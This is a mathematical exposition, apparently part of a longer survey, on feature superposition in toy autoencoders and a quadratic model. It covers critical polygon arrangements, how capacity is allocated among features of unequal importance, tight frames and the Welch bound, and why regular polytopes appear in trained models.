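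The Thomson comparison applies to the column for unit vectors without biases, where the hexagon has the highest loss of the three arrangements. If the lengths can vary but the biases stay at zero, the best vectors are shorter than 1, because shrinking them is the only way to reduce interference. With biases, the best vectors are longer than 1. Spreading points over a unit sphere would therefore have given the wrong lengths and, for six features, the wrong shape.

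Two of these losses are slightly lower in the set-up of Chen and colleagues, where inputs are never empty. No term like L₀ penalises positive biases there, so the best bias for a dropped feature is its mean, 1/(2n). This lowers the feature's contribution to H from 1 to 1 − 3/(4n), or 0.875 for six features. The pentagon's loss becomes 0.0618, and the square's becomes 0.0972 if both of its dropped features have this bias, which leaves the order of the arrangements unchanged.

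A dropped feature with a negative bias can have a nonzero vector without changing the loss, as long as the vector is short enough for the biases to cancel every positive readout that it causes or receives. A small nonzero vector in a trained model therefore does not prove that the model stores the feature.

### What is proved about the polygons

Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, whether they contain all the features or leave some out. Because a regular polygon is symmetric, changing any one of its angles has the same effect on the loss. The angles must always add up to 360°, so they meet the conditions for a critical point. The length and the bias must then satisfy two polynomial equations, which the team solved by computer. They treated the square separately because the curvature of the loss there depends on the direction of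 approach.

For polygons with five to eight corners that contain all the features, the second-order change in the loss around the polygon is a sum of squares with positive coefficients, except in the directions that only rotate the whole figure. Each of these polygons is therefore a local minimum, meaning that no small change lowers the loss.

For polygons with more than eight corners, they conjecture but have not proved that the polygon is a critical point exactly when its number of corners is a multiple of 4. They checked every number of corners from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of 4 and found no admissible solution to the two equations. For multiples of 4, they plotted the two equations for up to 204 corners and always found a common solution.

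The published values for seven and eight corners show how little a proof of this kind says about global optimality. The next table lists the total H of the stored features, and the reduction in H compared with storing nothing:

| Corners | H of the stored features | Reduction in H |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 4.763 |
| 6 | 0.867 | 5.133 |
| 7 | 1.749 | 5.251 |
| 8 | 2.773 | 5.227 |

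Going from seven corners to eight raises H by 1.024, while leaving out the eighth feature adds only 1. With eight features in a plane, a heptagon that leaves one out (2.749) therefore has a lower loss than the octagon (2.773). The octagon is a proven critical point and a local minimum, but not the global minimum. Among these five shapes, the heptagon is the best for seven or more features. Eight charges on a circle, by contrast, would form an octagon. One of the solutions that Chen and colleagues list for twelve corners does worse still, and by the same formula it reduces H by about 4.95.

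For six features, nobody has ruled out an arrangement with a lower loss than the hexagon's. Chen and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have found every critical point. They found nothing better in their sampling experiments, which is some evidence that the hexagon is the global minimum. I expect it is, but the octagon is a reason not to rely on symmetry alone.

### More than two dimensions

A pentagon can also serve as one block among several in higher dimensions. For 2m + 1 features in m dimensions, one pentagon and m − 2 antipodal pairs have a total H of 0.237. The lowest possible total is at most this, and for seven features in three dimensions an arrangement without blocks has a lower total.

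The solution of Tammes's problem for seven points has one vector at the north pole, three at 77.9° from it, evenly spaced around the axis, and three at 133.5° from it, turned by 60° relative to the other three. Twelve pairs of vectors are 77.9° apart, with a cosine of 0.21, and all other pairs have negative overlaps. If every vector has a squared length of 1.25 and every feature has a bias of −0.17, the formula for H gives 0.102 for distortion and 0.073 for interference, or 0.175 in total, even though these lengths and biases are not fully optimised. The pentagon has fewer positive overlaps, but they are larger (a cosine of 0.31), and removing them takes a stronger bias. This comparison applies only to inputs with one active feature. When two are active, the pentagon and the pair have the advantage of not interfering with each other.

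Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove results for large m in a related model. They replace the ReLU and the bias with an odd power, such as the cube, and draw feature values symmetrically around zero. Like a negative bias, a power suppresses small overlaps, since cubing turns an overlap of 0.1 into 0.001. Compared with an output of zero, orthogonal storage reduces the loss by an amount of order pm. If the power is q, there are more than m^q features, and p is below about m^(−q), the best weights reduce the loss by an amount of order pm^q. With the cube and ten dimensions, this corresponds to a thousand features instead of ten, up to constant factors.

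The construction uses m^q unit vectors whose overlaps are at most of order 1/√m. When one feature is active, each of the others has a squared error of order m^(−q), so the total interference stays bounded however large m is. For very rare features, the upper and lower bounds agree in order of magnitude, but their constants are not determined, so the result does not identify a best arrangement. It also does not cover the ReLU model with biases.

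## How capacity is divided among features of unequal importance

Most of the results so far are for equally important features. When importances differ, total capacity still cannot exceed m, so a larger share for one feature leaves less for the rest. In 2022, Scherlis and colleagues treated this as an allocation problem. They solved it fully for a model related to the autoencoder, and the solution also explains much, but not all, of the autoencoder's behavior.

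### The marginal-benefit rule

Many weight matrices have the same capacities. The first step is to pick, for each list of capacities, the matrix with the lowest loss. The loss then depends on the capacities alone, and the problem becomes

$$\min\, L(C_1,\dots,C_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le C_i\le 1,\quad \sum_i C_i\le m$$

This step assumes that extra capacity never raises the loss, and that each list of capacities meeting the constraints corresponds to at least one weight matrix. Given the first assumption, leaving part of the budget unused cannot lower the loss, so the capacities add up to m.

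The marginal benefit of feature i is −∂L/∂C_i, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gains capacity. Suppose two features are both partly stored, with marginal benefits of 5 and 3. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from the second to the first lowers the loss by about 0.02, so this division of capacity was not optimal. At the optimum, all partly stored features must therefore have the same marginal benefit, μ. A feature with a whole dimension can have a higher one, because it has no room for more capacity. A dropped feature can have a lower one, because it has nothing to give up:

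$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}\;\begin{cases}\le \mu & \text{if } C_i=0\\ =\mu & \text{if } 0<C_i<1\\ \ge \mu & \text{if } C_i=1\end{cases}$$

Whether features share dimensions depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature gains more of it. If the marginal benefit falls (diminishing returns), an important feature gains capacity only until its marginal benefit has dropped to the level of the others, so several features can each end up with a fraction of a dimension.

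If a feature's marginal benefit rises with its capacity (increasing returns), fractional capacities are unstable. When two partly stored features have equal marginal benefits, moving a little capacity from one to the other raises the receiver's marginal benefit and lowers the donor's, so moving more in the same direction lowers the loss further. This continues until the donor has no capacity or the receiver has a whole dimension. At most one feature could keep a fraction, and none does because the budget m is a whole number.

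The argument doesn't depend on the exact definition of capacity, as long as the two assumptions hold. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) later applies it with capacity replaced by a score for how cleanly a network isolates each feature. At that model's optimum, the most important features get high scores, and some less important features are partially isolated.

### A model with squared activations

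To find the capacities themselves, one needs the loss as a function of capacity. For the autoencoder nobody has a general formula. Scherlis and colleagues therefore changed the task. Their model has to compute a single number, a weighted sum of squares, and does so with m neurons that square their inputs:

$$y=\sum_i v_i x_i^2,\qquad \tilde y=|Wx|^2+b$$

The model could represent all n features without error if it had a neuron for each, but it has only m neurons, so it has to leave some features out or let features share neurons. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is the expected value of (ỹ − y)².

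The positive coefficient v_i is the feature's importance in this model. It is part of the target, unlike the autoencoder's importance I_i, which multiplies an error. The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to v_i², so doubling v_i is comparable to quadrupling I_i.

Write a_i for the squared length |W_i|². The model's error is then

$$\tilde y-y=\sum_i (a_i-v_i)\,x_i^2+\sum_{i\ne j}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_ix_j+b$$

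The best bias cancels the average error. The remaining terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The variance of x_i² is k − 1, where k is the average of x_i⁴. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, this average is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed the values are. The product x_i x_j has variance 1. The expected loss is therefore

$$L=(k-1)\sum_i (a_i-v_i)^2+2\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

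The first sum is the error in the squares that the model should compute. The second comes from products of different features, which affect the output but are not part of the target. Scherlis and colleagues call these "hallucinated correlations."

By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to a_i²/C_i − a_i². Substituting this gives

$$L=\sum_i\left[(k-1)(a_i-v_i)^2+2a_i^2\left(\frac{1}{C_i}-1\right)\right]$$

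Each feature now has its own term, containing only its squared length and its capacity. Features affect one another only through the shared budget. This makes the problem solvable, and it is a special property of this loss.

For a fixed capacity, setting the derivative with respect to a_i to zero gives the best squared length:

$$a_i=\frac{(k-1)\,v_i\,C_i}{2+(k-3)\,C_i}$$

With that length, the feature's loss and marginal benefit are

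$$L_i=(k-1)\,v_i^2\cdot\frac{2(1-C_i)}{2+(k-3)\,C_i},\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i}=2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{2+(k-3)\,C_i}\right)^2$$

### The threshold at a kurtosis of 3

C_i appears only in the denominator of the marginal benefit formula, where it is multiplied by k − 3. If k is greater than 3, the marginal benefit falls as C_i grows, so features can share dimensions. If k is less than 3, the marginal benefit rises, so the model gives one dimension to each of the m features with the largest v_i and drops the rest.

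The fraction of a feature's loss that remains at each capacity shows the difference:

| Capacity | k = 1.8 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 88% | 75% | 43% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 50% | 20% |
| 3/4 | 45% | 25% | 8% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At k = 9, giving a feature half a dimension removes 80% of its loss, so splitting one dimension between two equally important features leaves a much lower total loss than storing one and dropping the other. At k = 1.8, half a dimension removes only 29%.

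Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values have mean 0 and kurtosis κ, then its overall kurtosis k is κ/p. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A uniform distribution centred on 0 has a kurtosis of 9/5, so features with uniform active values have k = 9/(5p) and reach the threshold of 3 at p = 0.6. Features whose active values have a fixed magnitude and random sign have k = 1/p, so they reach the threshold at p = 1/3.

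Each feature's variance stays at 1, so a rare feature must take large values when it is active. Its square then varies a great deal, while the product of two different features still has variance 1. As features become rarer, errors in the squares therefore add more to the loss relative to hallucinated correlations, and features overlap more in the best model.

The two thresholds in p are close to the earlier ones for the antipodal pair in the autoencoder, which were 4/7 for uniform features and 1/3 for on/off features when the model outputs the mean of a dropped feature. The two models have different losses, so this may be a coincidence. Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold of 3 to a model with another objective or with features that are not centred on zero, and both are true of the autoencoder.

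At k = 3, the loss is twice the squared distance between WᵀW and the diagonal matrix of the v_i. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the loss is then lowest when each of the m most important features gets its own dimension, as in the linear autoencoder. If some importances are equal, other divisions have the same loss.

Training also reaches this all-or-nothing solution in a near-identical model, according to both theory and experiments. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, study a network of squaring neurons that learns a weighted sum of squares from normally distributed inputs, whose kurtosis is 3. The importances fall off as a power law. They prove that, when the input has many dimensions, gradient descent in the limit of small steps learns the features one after another. The time needed to learn each feature is inversely proportional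 to its importance, and learning stops when the network's width is essentially used up.

### The clipped linear rule

For k above 3, the marginal-benefit rule requires the expression in the large brackets to have the same value, λ, for every partly stored feature. The shared marginal benefit μ is then 2λ². Solving for the capacity gives

$$C_i=\frac{1}{k-3}\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{\lambda}-2\right)$$

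with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The value of λ follows from the condition that the capacities add up to m.

Capacity therefore rises linearly with v_i between two limits. The model does not represent a feature if v_i is below 2λ/(k − 1) and gives it a whole dimension if v_i is above λ. The upper limit is (k − 1)/2 times the lower one, so the range in which features share dimensions is wider for sparser features. At k = 9, the most important partly stored feature can have up to four times the v_i of the least important one.

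A feature with its own dimension has squared length a_i = v_i, the value needed to match the target. A partly stored feature has a smaller squared length, a_i = λC_i < v_i, because a shorter vector causes less interference.

Scherlis and colleagues found this solution without first checking that a weight matrix could have these capacities and lengths, then proved that one always exists. The solution is the global minimum because every weight matrix satisfies the limit on total capacity and, with k above 3, the loss is a convex function of the capacities.

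### Six features in three dimensions

Take six features, three dimensions and k = 9, which corresponds to p = 0.2 for uniform values. One feature has importance V and the other five have importance 1. When all six are partly stored, adding up the capacities gives

$$\lambda=\frac{4(5+V)}{15},\qquad C_1=\frac{5V}{5+V}-\frac{1}{3}$$

At V = 1, all six features have a capacity of 1/2 and a squared length of 0.8, and the total loss is 9.6. Storing three features perfectly and dropping the other three would give a loss of 24.

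Suppose V rises to 1.5. Before the capacities change, the first feature has a marginal benefit of 11.5 and the other five have 5.1 each. Moving capacity from those five to the first therefore lowers the loss until all six marginal benefits equal 6.0. The first feature then has a capacity of 0.82.

| Importance V | Capacity of the first feature | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.357 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
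| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 1.82 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

Outside the two limits, the capacities stop changing. Once the first feature has its own dimension, making it more important only lengthens its vector, and the other five features share the remaining two dimensions equally.

The limits move apart as the features become sparser:

| Activation probability p | Kurtosis k | Ignored below V = | Whole dimension from V = |
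|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.357 | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

The lower limit goes to zero, so very rare features almost always get some capacity. The upper limit never exceeds (n − 1)/(m − 1), which is 2.5 here. A feature 2.5 times as important as the others therefore has its own dimension, no matter how rare the features are. Dropping this feature adds 6.25 times as much loss as dropping any one of the others.

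In this example, three antipodal pairs at right angles have exactly the required capacities and lengths at V = 1, so they tie for the lowest loss. At V = 1.5, they cannot have the required capacities. The two capacities in a pair always add up to 1, so a feature with the required 0.82 would leave its partner 0.18 instead of 0.44. The lowest loss for three pairs is then 11.07, slightly above the optimum of 10.71, which is reached when all six features share the three dimensions as a single block.

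### Phase diagrams for three activation functions

Scherlis and colleagues plotted the capacity of one feature against its relative importance and the sparsity of all the features. In their own model, with six features and three neurons, the diagram from trained networks looked much like the calculated one. As the feature becomes more important than the others, its capacity jumps from 0 to 1 if features are common, but rises steadily if they are rare, passing through a region where the feature shares dimensions with others.

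The line of jumps ends where the kurtosis is 3 and all importances are equal. At this point the marginal benefit of capacity is constant and the same for every feature, so any division that uses the whole budget is optimal. The diagram resembles those of physical systems in which a line of abrupt changes ends at a critical point and gives way to gradual change. The team noted this resemblance but considered it unclear whether the finer properties of physical critical points have any counterpart here.

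They then trained both their model and the 2022 autoencoder with squares, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed version of ReLU) as activation functions. In their own model, they changed the function in the target as well as in the network. Each model had six features, in either three or five dimensions.

Their own model showed the same general pattern every time, with a sharp switch at mild sparsity and a gradual one at high sparsity. The solution above covers only the quadratic case, so this is the best evidence that the account applies beyond it. The number of dimensions also made little difference.

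The autoencoder's diagrams also had regions in which the model ignored the feature, gave it a whole dimension, or let it share one. But the sharing region was wider, and in much of it the feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2 instead of changing steadily with importance. The team attributed this plateau to antipodal pairs.

With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder's features shared dimensions even when one was orders of magnitude more important than the rest. This did not happen in the quadratic model or in the autoencoder with six features in five dimensions.

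The loss formulas from the previous sections explain this contrast. Six features fit into three dimensions as three antipodal pairs. If the important feature has a dimension to itself, the other five must fit into two, where the best option considered earlier is a pentagon, with a loss of about 0.08p. Keeping the important feature in a pair gives a loss of about p²(1 + V)/6, where V is now its importance in the autoencoder's sense. To leading order in p, sharing gives the lower loss until V reaches about 0.5/p, or roughly 50 at p = 0.01, and this threshold grows without bound as p falls.

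In five dimensions, by contrast, the other five features fit into the remaining four dimensions with a single antipodal pair. The only choice is which features form that pair, and the important feature gets its own dimension as soon as V exceeds 1.

### What carries over to the autoencoder

The limit on total capacity still applies, since it holds for any weight matrix. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained 3,200 autoencoders with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.01. Total capacity was close to this limit, m, throughout, falling slightly short when features were very rare. Because the features were equally important, these runs do not test how capacity is divided among features of unequal importance.

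In both models, the most important features can each have a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions if features are sparse enough. The marginal-benefit rule explains why so many features get exactly 0 or 1 dimensions, since a feature gets a fraction only if its marginal benefit can match that of the others.

The clipped linear rule for the quadratic model does not carry over to the autoencoder, where capacity plateaus at 1/2. In the quadratic model, the target for a feature's squared length is v_i, so more important features have longer vectors. In the autoencoder, the target is 1 for every stored feature, because each has to be reproduced at its true size. Within an antipodal pair with squared lengths a₁ and a₂, the first feature's capacity is a₁/(a₁ + a₂). If both squared lengths are near 1, this is near 1/2 whatever the importances are.

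Shortening the less important feature's vector would give the other feature more capacity, but it causes an error whenever the shortened feature is active and helps only when both features are active. At p = 0.01, a feature ten times as important as its partner should therefore have a capacity within 0.01 of 1/2. In the quadratic model, a feature would have a capacity of 0.77 if dropping it caused ten times as much loss as dropping its partner.

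The same conflict makes a single large block less suitable for the autoencoder. Within a block, capacity is proportional to squared length when the features use the whole budget, so unequal capacities require unequal lengths. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this is why the autoencoder tends to form many small blocks. Each must have a whole number of dimensions, but the model can scale each block independently without changing any capacities. The quadratic model doesn't benefit from this freedom, because its best capacities are already proportional to its best squared lengths within a block.

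Capacity is also less informative about the loss in the autoencoder than in the quadratic model, because it ignores the signs of the overlaps. The quadratic model's loss depends only on the squared overlaps, but the ReLU makes the autoencoder's loss depend on the signs too.

In the autoencoder, returns to capacity sometimes increase rather than diminish. At the point where the optimum switches between dropping a much less important feature and pairing it with another, giving that feature a small weight raises the total loss, but giving it a full-length one does not. The first bit of capacity therefore lowers the less important feature's loss by less than it raises the other's, while later bits lower it by more. As a result, the less important feature's capacity jumps from 0 to about 1/2, whereas in the quadratic model it would grow gradually from zero.

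Even equally important features can receive unequal shares for this reason. For three equal features in two dimensions, the quadratic model gives each a capacity of 2/3 whenever k is above 3. In the autoencoder's optimum for rare uniform features, two features form an antipodal pair and the third has its own dimension, so their capacities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Guo and colleagues found a more extreme split in large autoencoders that were narrow for their number of features. The trained models stored some features and dropped the rest, even though all the features were identical. When activation probabilities differed, the more frequent features were more likely to be stored and took up more space.

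## Why regular polytopes appear

Trained autoencoders often arrange equally important features as pairs, triangles, pentagons and other symmetric shapes, with a total capacity close to the limit m. Full use of capacity explains part of this regularity, because it requires the features to form perpendicular groups, with each group spread evenly. Many irregular arrangements also use the full capacity, and the ReLU and the bias determine which arrangement appears.

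### Overlaps and shapes

The columns of W are n points in m-dimensional space. The matrix WᵀW contains their squared lengths and dot products, which determine the points up to a rotation or reflection. Conversely, every symmetric n-by-n matrix with rank at most m and no negative eigenvalues equals WᵀW for some W. Elhage and colleagues describe this as an exact correspondence between polytopes and strategies for superposition. The position of the origin is part of the shape, because dot products depend on it.

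One can also construct a shape from the directions that W maps to zero, by projecting n perpendicular unit vectors, one per feature, onto the subspace perpendicular to those directions. If W maps only multiples of (1, 1, …, 1) to zero, the projected vectors all have squared length 1 − 1/n, and any two have a dot product of −1/n. Scaled to length 1, they have dot products of −1/m, where m = n − 1. These vectors are the vertices of a regular simplex, which is an antipodal pair for n = 2, a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4.

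Elhage and colleagues called the simplex "in some sense the 'minimal possible superposition'" and argued that (1, 1, …, 1) is the best direction to ignore. For rare features with uniform values, it is not. The calculation for the triangle extends to any m, and to leading order in p the simplex has a loss of

$$p^2\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{m-1}{6m^2}\right)$$

One antipodal pair with a dedicated dimension for every other feature has a loss of p²/3, which is lower for every m above 1. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain the triangles and tetrahedra in trained models.

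### The capacity of each shape

A set of vectors is a tight frame if their squared projections add up to the same number λ in every direction. In matrix form, WWᵀ = λI. For k unit vectors in d dimensions, adding up the diagonal entries gives λd = k, so λ = k/d. The denominator of a feature's capacity is the sum of squared projections onto that feature's own direction, which is λ. Each feature therefore has capacity

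$$C_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}=\frac{d}{k}$$

Ivanov and colleagues use this formula to assign capacities to the shapes from the 2022 experiments. It also covers the other standard shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Equilateral triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Simplex | m + 1 | m | m/(m + 1) |
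| Regular pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Regular polygon | k | 2 | 2/k |
| Octahedron | 6 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Cube | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| Square antiprism of the right height | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| Icosahedron | 12 | 3 | 1/4 |

Regular shapes are tight frames because of their symmetry. If the squared projections added up to more in one direction than in others, every rotation that maps the shape onto itself would have to preserve that direction. The rotations of a regular polygon or polyhedron share no such direction.

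A square antiprism is a box with its top face turned by 45°. Its symmetries preserve the vertical axis, so it is a tight frame only when its height equals the side of its square faces, as in a cube. If all its edges have the same length, it is slightly flatter, and each feature has a capacity of 0.366 instead of 0.375.

### Shapes in perpendicular subspaces

A tegum product combines two shapes by placing them in perpendicular subspaces with a common centre. A triangle and an antipodal pair form a triangular bipyramid, which has five corners in three dimensions. Two antipodal pairs form a square, and three form an octahedron.

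Corners from different factors have a dot product of zero, so features in one factor don't interfere with features in another, and each feature keeps the capacity it has within its own factor. In the bipyramid, each of the triangle's three features has a capacity of 2/3, and each of the pair's two features has 1/2. Elhage and colleagues found features at these two levels, where one might have expected all five to share the space equally, with 3/5 each. They suggested that many solutions in higher dimensions are products of one-, two- and three-dimensional shapes.

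Perpendicular factors also limit how many features can interfere at once. At p = 0.05, a feature's partner in an antipodal pair is active 5% of the time. In a pentagon, at least one of the other four features is active 19% of the time. In a single block of 60 features, at least one other feature is active 95% of the time, and about three others are active on average, so their interference can add up.

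### What full use of capacity implies

Scherlis and colleagues proved in 2022 that only this block structure uses all the capacity. They call a matrix efficient if its capacities add up to m. In every efficient matrix, the nonzero feature vectors split into mutually perpendicular blocks, and each block is a tight frame for its own subspace. Conversely, any matrix made of such blocks is efficient if the blocks together span the space.

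The proof starts from the earlier bound on total capacity. C_i is the squared cosine of the angle between row i of WᵀW and coordinate axis i. The total reaches m only if every row points along the projection of its axis onto the space that the rows span. Let P be the matrix of that projection. Then there are positive numbers λ_i with

$$W_i\cdot W_j=\lambda_i P_{ij}$$

Both WᵀW and P are symmetric, so λ_iP_ij = λ_jP_ij. If λ_i and λ_j differ, P_ij is zero and the two features are perpendicular. Within a group of features that share the same λ, WᵀW is λ times a projection, so all its nonzero eigenvalues equal λ. WWᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the group is a tight frame. A group may split further into perpendicular blocks with the same λ.

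Within a block, a feature's capacity is |W_i|²/λ. Lengthening one feature's vector while keeping the block tight raises that feature's capacity and makes its vector more nearly perpendicular to the others. When its capacity reaches 1, the feature separates into its own block.

The theorem puts no further restriction on the capacities. Scherlis and colleagues show that any list of numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to m is possible, even in a single tight frame. One step of their construction replaces a vector w with two vectors on the same line, w cos θ and −w sin θ. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, WWᵀ doesn't change, and the two new features divide the old one's capacity in a ratio set by θ.

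### The spectral version

In 2026 Ivanov and colleagues reached the same block structure through the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which they call the frame operator. An eigenspace is a subspace in which WWᵀ multiplies every vector by the same number, its eigenvalue. Suppose that W has rank m, and let q_ik be the fraction of |W_i|² that lies in the eigenspace with eigenvalue λ_k. For each feature, the proof compares the capacity with a second quantity, the leverage score ℓ_i:

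$$C_i=\frac{|W_i|^2}{\sum_k q_{ik}\lambda_k},\qquad \ell_i=W_i^T(WW^T)^{-1}W_i=|W_i|^2\sum_k\frac{q_{ik}}{\lambda_k}$$

The main steps are:

1. The leverage scores always add up to m, because their sum is the trace of (WWᵀ)⁻¹WWᵀ, the m-by-m identity matrix.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of λ_k times the average of 1/λ_k is at least 1. C_i is therefore at most ℓ_i, and the two are equal only if W_i lies entirely in one eigenspace.
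3. If the capacities also add up to m, no feature can have C_i below ℓ_i. Every feature then lies in a single eigenspace, which Ivanov and colleagues call spectral localization.
4. Eigenspaces with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so only the features inside an eigenspace contribute to WWᵀ there. Their contributions add up to λ_k times the identity, so they form a tight frame.

Scherlis and colleagues had already proved this structure, but the new proof also measures how far each feature is from it. One eigenspace can contain several blocks. A triangle of unit vectors has eigenvalue 3/2 and an antipodal pair has eigenvalue 2, so they occupy different eigenspaces. But thirty mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs all have eigenvalue 2, so they occupy a single 30-dimensional eigenspace, as would one irregular tight frame of 60 unit vectors.

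The theorem assumes that the capacities add up to exactly m, but in the 3,200 trained models they only came close. Ivanov and colleagues therefore also bound the effect of a small shortfall. If the total is at least 99% of m, features whose capacity is 10% or more below their leverage score hold at most a tenth of the total leverage.

However, a total capacity close to m is only weak evidence of an exact tight frame. By another of their bounds, a feature spread over eigenspaces with eigenvalues between 1.8 and 2.2 still has at least 99% of the capacity its leverage allows. The square antiprism with equal edges has even less balanced eigenvalues (2.96, 2.96 and 2.09), yet it uses 98% of the available capacity.

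### The Welch bound and the shapes that tie

Neither theorem says which tight frame a block will form. For equal lengths, the total squared overlap does not settle this either. In 1974 L. R. Welch found a lower limit on that total for n unit vectors in m dimensions:

$$\sum_{i,j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2\ \ge\ \frac{n^2}{m}$$

*Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (Mixon, Needham and colleagues, 2021) gives a one-line proof of the inequality. The squared entries of WWᵀ − (n/m)I add up to the left side minus the right side, and a sum of squares cannot be negative. The two sides are equal exactly when WWᵀ = (n/m)I, so every tight frame of n unit vectors in m dimensions attains the minimum. Mixon and colleagues work with complex vectors, and *Minimization of the Probabilistic p-frame Potential* (2011) states the result for real ones.

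Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, also write the bound for distinct vectors only. Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives the smallest possible mean squared overlap:

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

For five vectors in a plane this is 3/(2 × 4) = 3/8. In a regular pentagon, each vector has two neighbours at 72°, with a squared cosine of 0.095, and two others at 144°, with a squared cosine of 0.655. The mean is 0.375, so the pentagon reaches the bound. (The capacity of 3/8 in the table is a different quantity.)

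Other sets of five unit vectors in the plane can give every feature the same capacity as the regular pentagon does. One such set combines three unit vectors pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle with two perpendicular unit vectors. In every direction, the squared projections of the first three sum to 3/2 and those of the perpendicular pair sum to 1, for a total of 5/2, the same as for the pentagon. Every feature therefore has a capacity of 2/5, whatever the angle between the triangle and the pair.

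Up to rotation, such arrangements form a two-parameter family that includes the regular pentagon. Unit vectors in a plane form a tight frame exactly when doubling all their angles gives vectors that add up to zero. This puts two conditions on the five angles, and rotating the whole figure accounts for one more, which leaves two angles free.

Reversing a vector gives further ties, because W_i and −W_i contribute equally to WWᵀ. Ivanov and colleagues write that a tight frame of d + 1 features in d dimensions must be a simplex, but reversing one vector of a triangle gives a tight frame of three unit vectors in a plane that is not a simplex. Their formal test excludes this case by requiring the vectors to sum to zero.

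### How the ReLU and the bias choose among them

The loss depends on the signs of the dot products between feature vectors because of the ReLU, while capacity ignores them. With unit vectors and zero biases, the triangle has no loss on inputs with one active feature. Reversing one of its vectors changes two of the three dot products from −1/2 to +1/2. This adds 4 × 1/4 = 1 to the bracket in the formula for L₁, as much as dropping a feature.

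The five-vector examples differ in the same way. The pentagon's positive overlaps add 0.95 to the bracket. The triangle with two perpendicular vectors adds 2.27 if those two vectors lie 45° on either side of one of the triangle's corners. Storing four features as a square and dropping the fifth adds only 1, so the triangle arrangement is worse than leaving a feature out, even though it has the same capacities as the pentagon.

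With a negative bias, the sizes of the individual overlaps also matter. In the one-active formula of Chen and colleagues, when the bias is −β, an overlap d contributes only if it exceeds β, and it then adds (d − β)³/d. A few large overlaps can therefore be worse than several moderate ones.

Eight features in three dimensions illustrate this. The next table gives H per feature, which is proportional to the one-active loss, at approximately the best common length and bias:

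| Arrangement | Total capacity | Positive cosines for each feature | H per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 3 | three of 0.33 | 0.062 |
| Square antiprism, cube height | 3 | two of 0.33, two of 0.14 | 0.056 |
| Square antiprism, equal edges | 2.93 | four of 0.26 | 0.039 |

The cube and the antiprism have the same capacities and the same total squared overlap. Turning the cube's top face to make the antiprism changes only how each feature's squared overlap is distributed. One of the three larger positive overlaps is replaced by two small ones, which the bias removes completely. Ivanov and colleagues note that capacity does not distinguish the two shapes, and that the 2022 experiments produced the antiprism.

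The antiprism with equal edges has the lowest H of the three, although it doesn't use all the capacity. Its largest overlap is smaller, so it needs only a weaker bias, which distorts the features' own values less. The seven-feature arrangement without blocks in the section on the one-active limit also uses slightly less than the full capacity, 2.99 out of 3. So the arrangement with the lowest loss doesn't always use all the capacity, and the block theorems describe such optima only approximately.

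In a plane, the same formula helps explain why the angles are equal. Near the regular pentagon, only neighbouring features have positive overlaps. The interference between two neighbours grows faster and faster as the angle between them shrinks, so narrowing one angle by a degree and widening another by the same amount adds more interference than it removes.

### One large block or many small ones

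In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, the marginal benefit of capacity is 2(|W_i|²/C_i)². When all the capacity is in use, |W_i|²/C_i is the eigenvalue of the feature's block. All partly stored features must have the same marginal benefit at the optimum, so they share one eigenvalue and together form a single tight frame.

Five equally important features in three dimensions show how this differs from the autoencoder. All the arrangements below use unit vectors and have a total capacity of 3. The last column gives the autoencoder's loss for rare uniform features, to leading order in p:

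| Arrangement | Eigenvalues | Total squared overlap | Autoencoder loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tight frame | 5/3 | 8.33 | proportional to p |
| Triangle and antipodal pair | 3/2 and 2 | 8.5 | 0.71p² |
| Two antipodal pairs and a dedicated dimension | 2 and 1 | 9 | 0.67p² |

Among these arrangements, those with lower loss have higher total squared overlap. The quadratic model penalises total squared overlap, so it favours the single tight frame when the vectors have equal lengths. Benedetto and Fickus proved in 2003 that every local minimum of total squared overlap is also a global minimum. Mixon and colleagues show that, for unit vectors, its critical points are the arrangements in which every vector is an eigenvector of WWᵀ. The triangle with a pair and the two pairs with a dedicated dimension are both critical points, but small changes to either can lower the total squared overlap.

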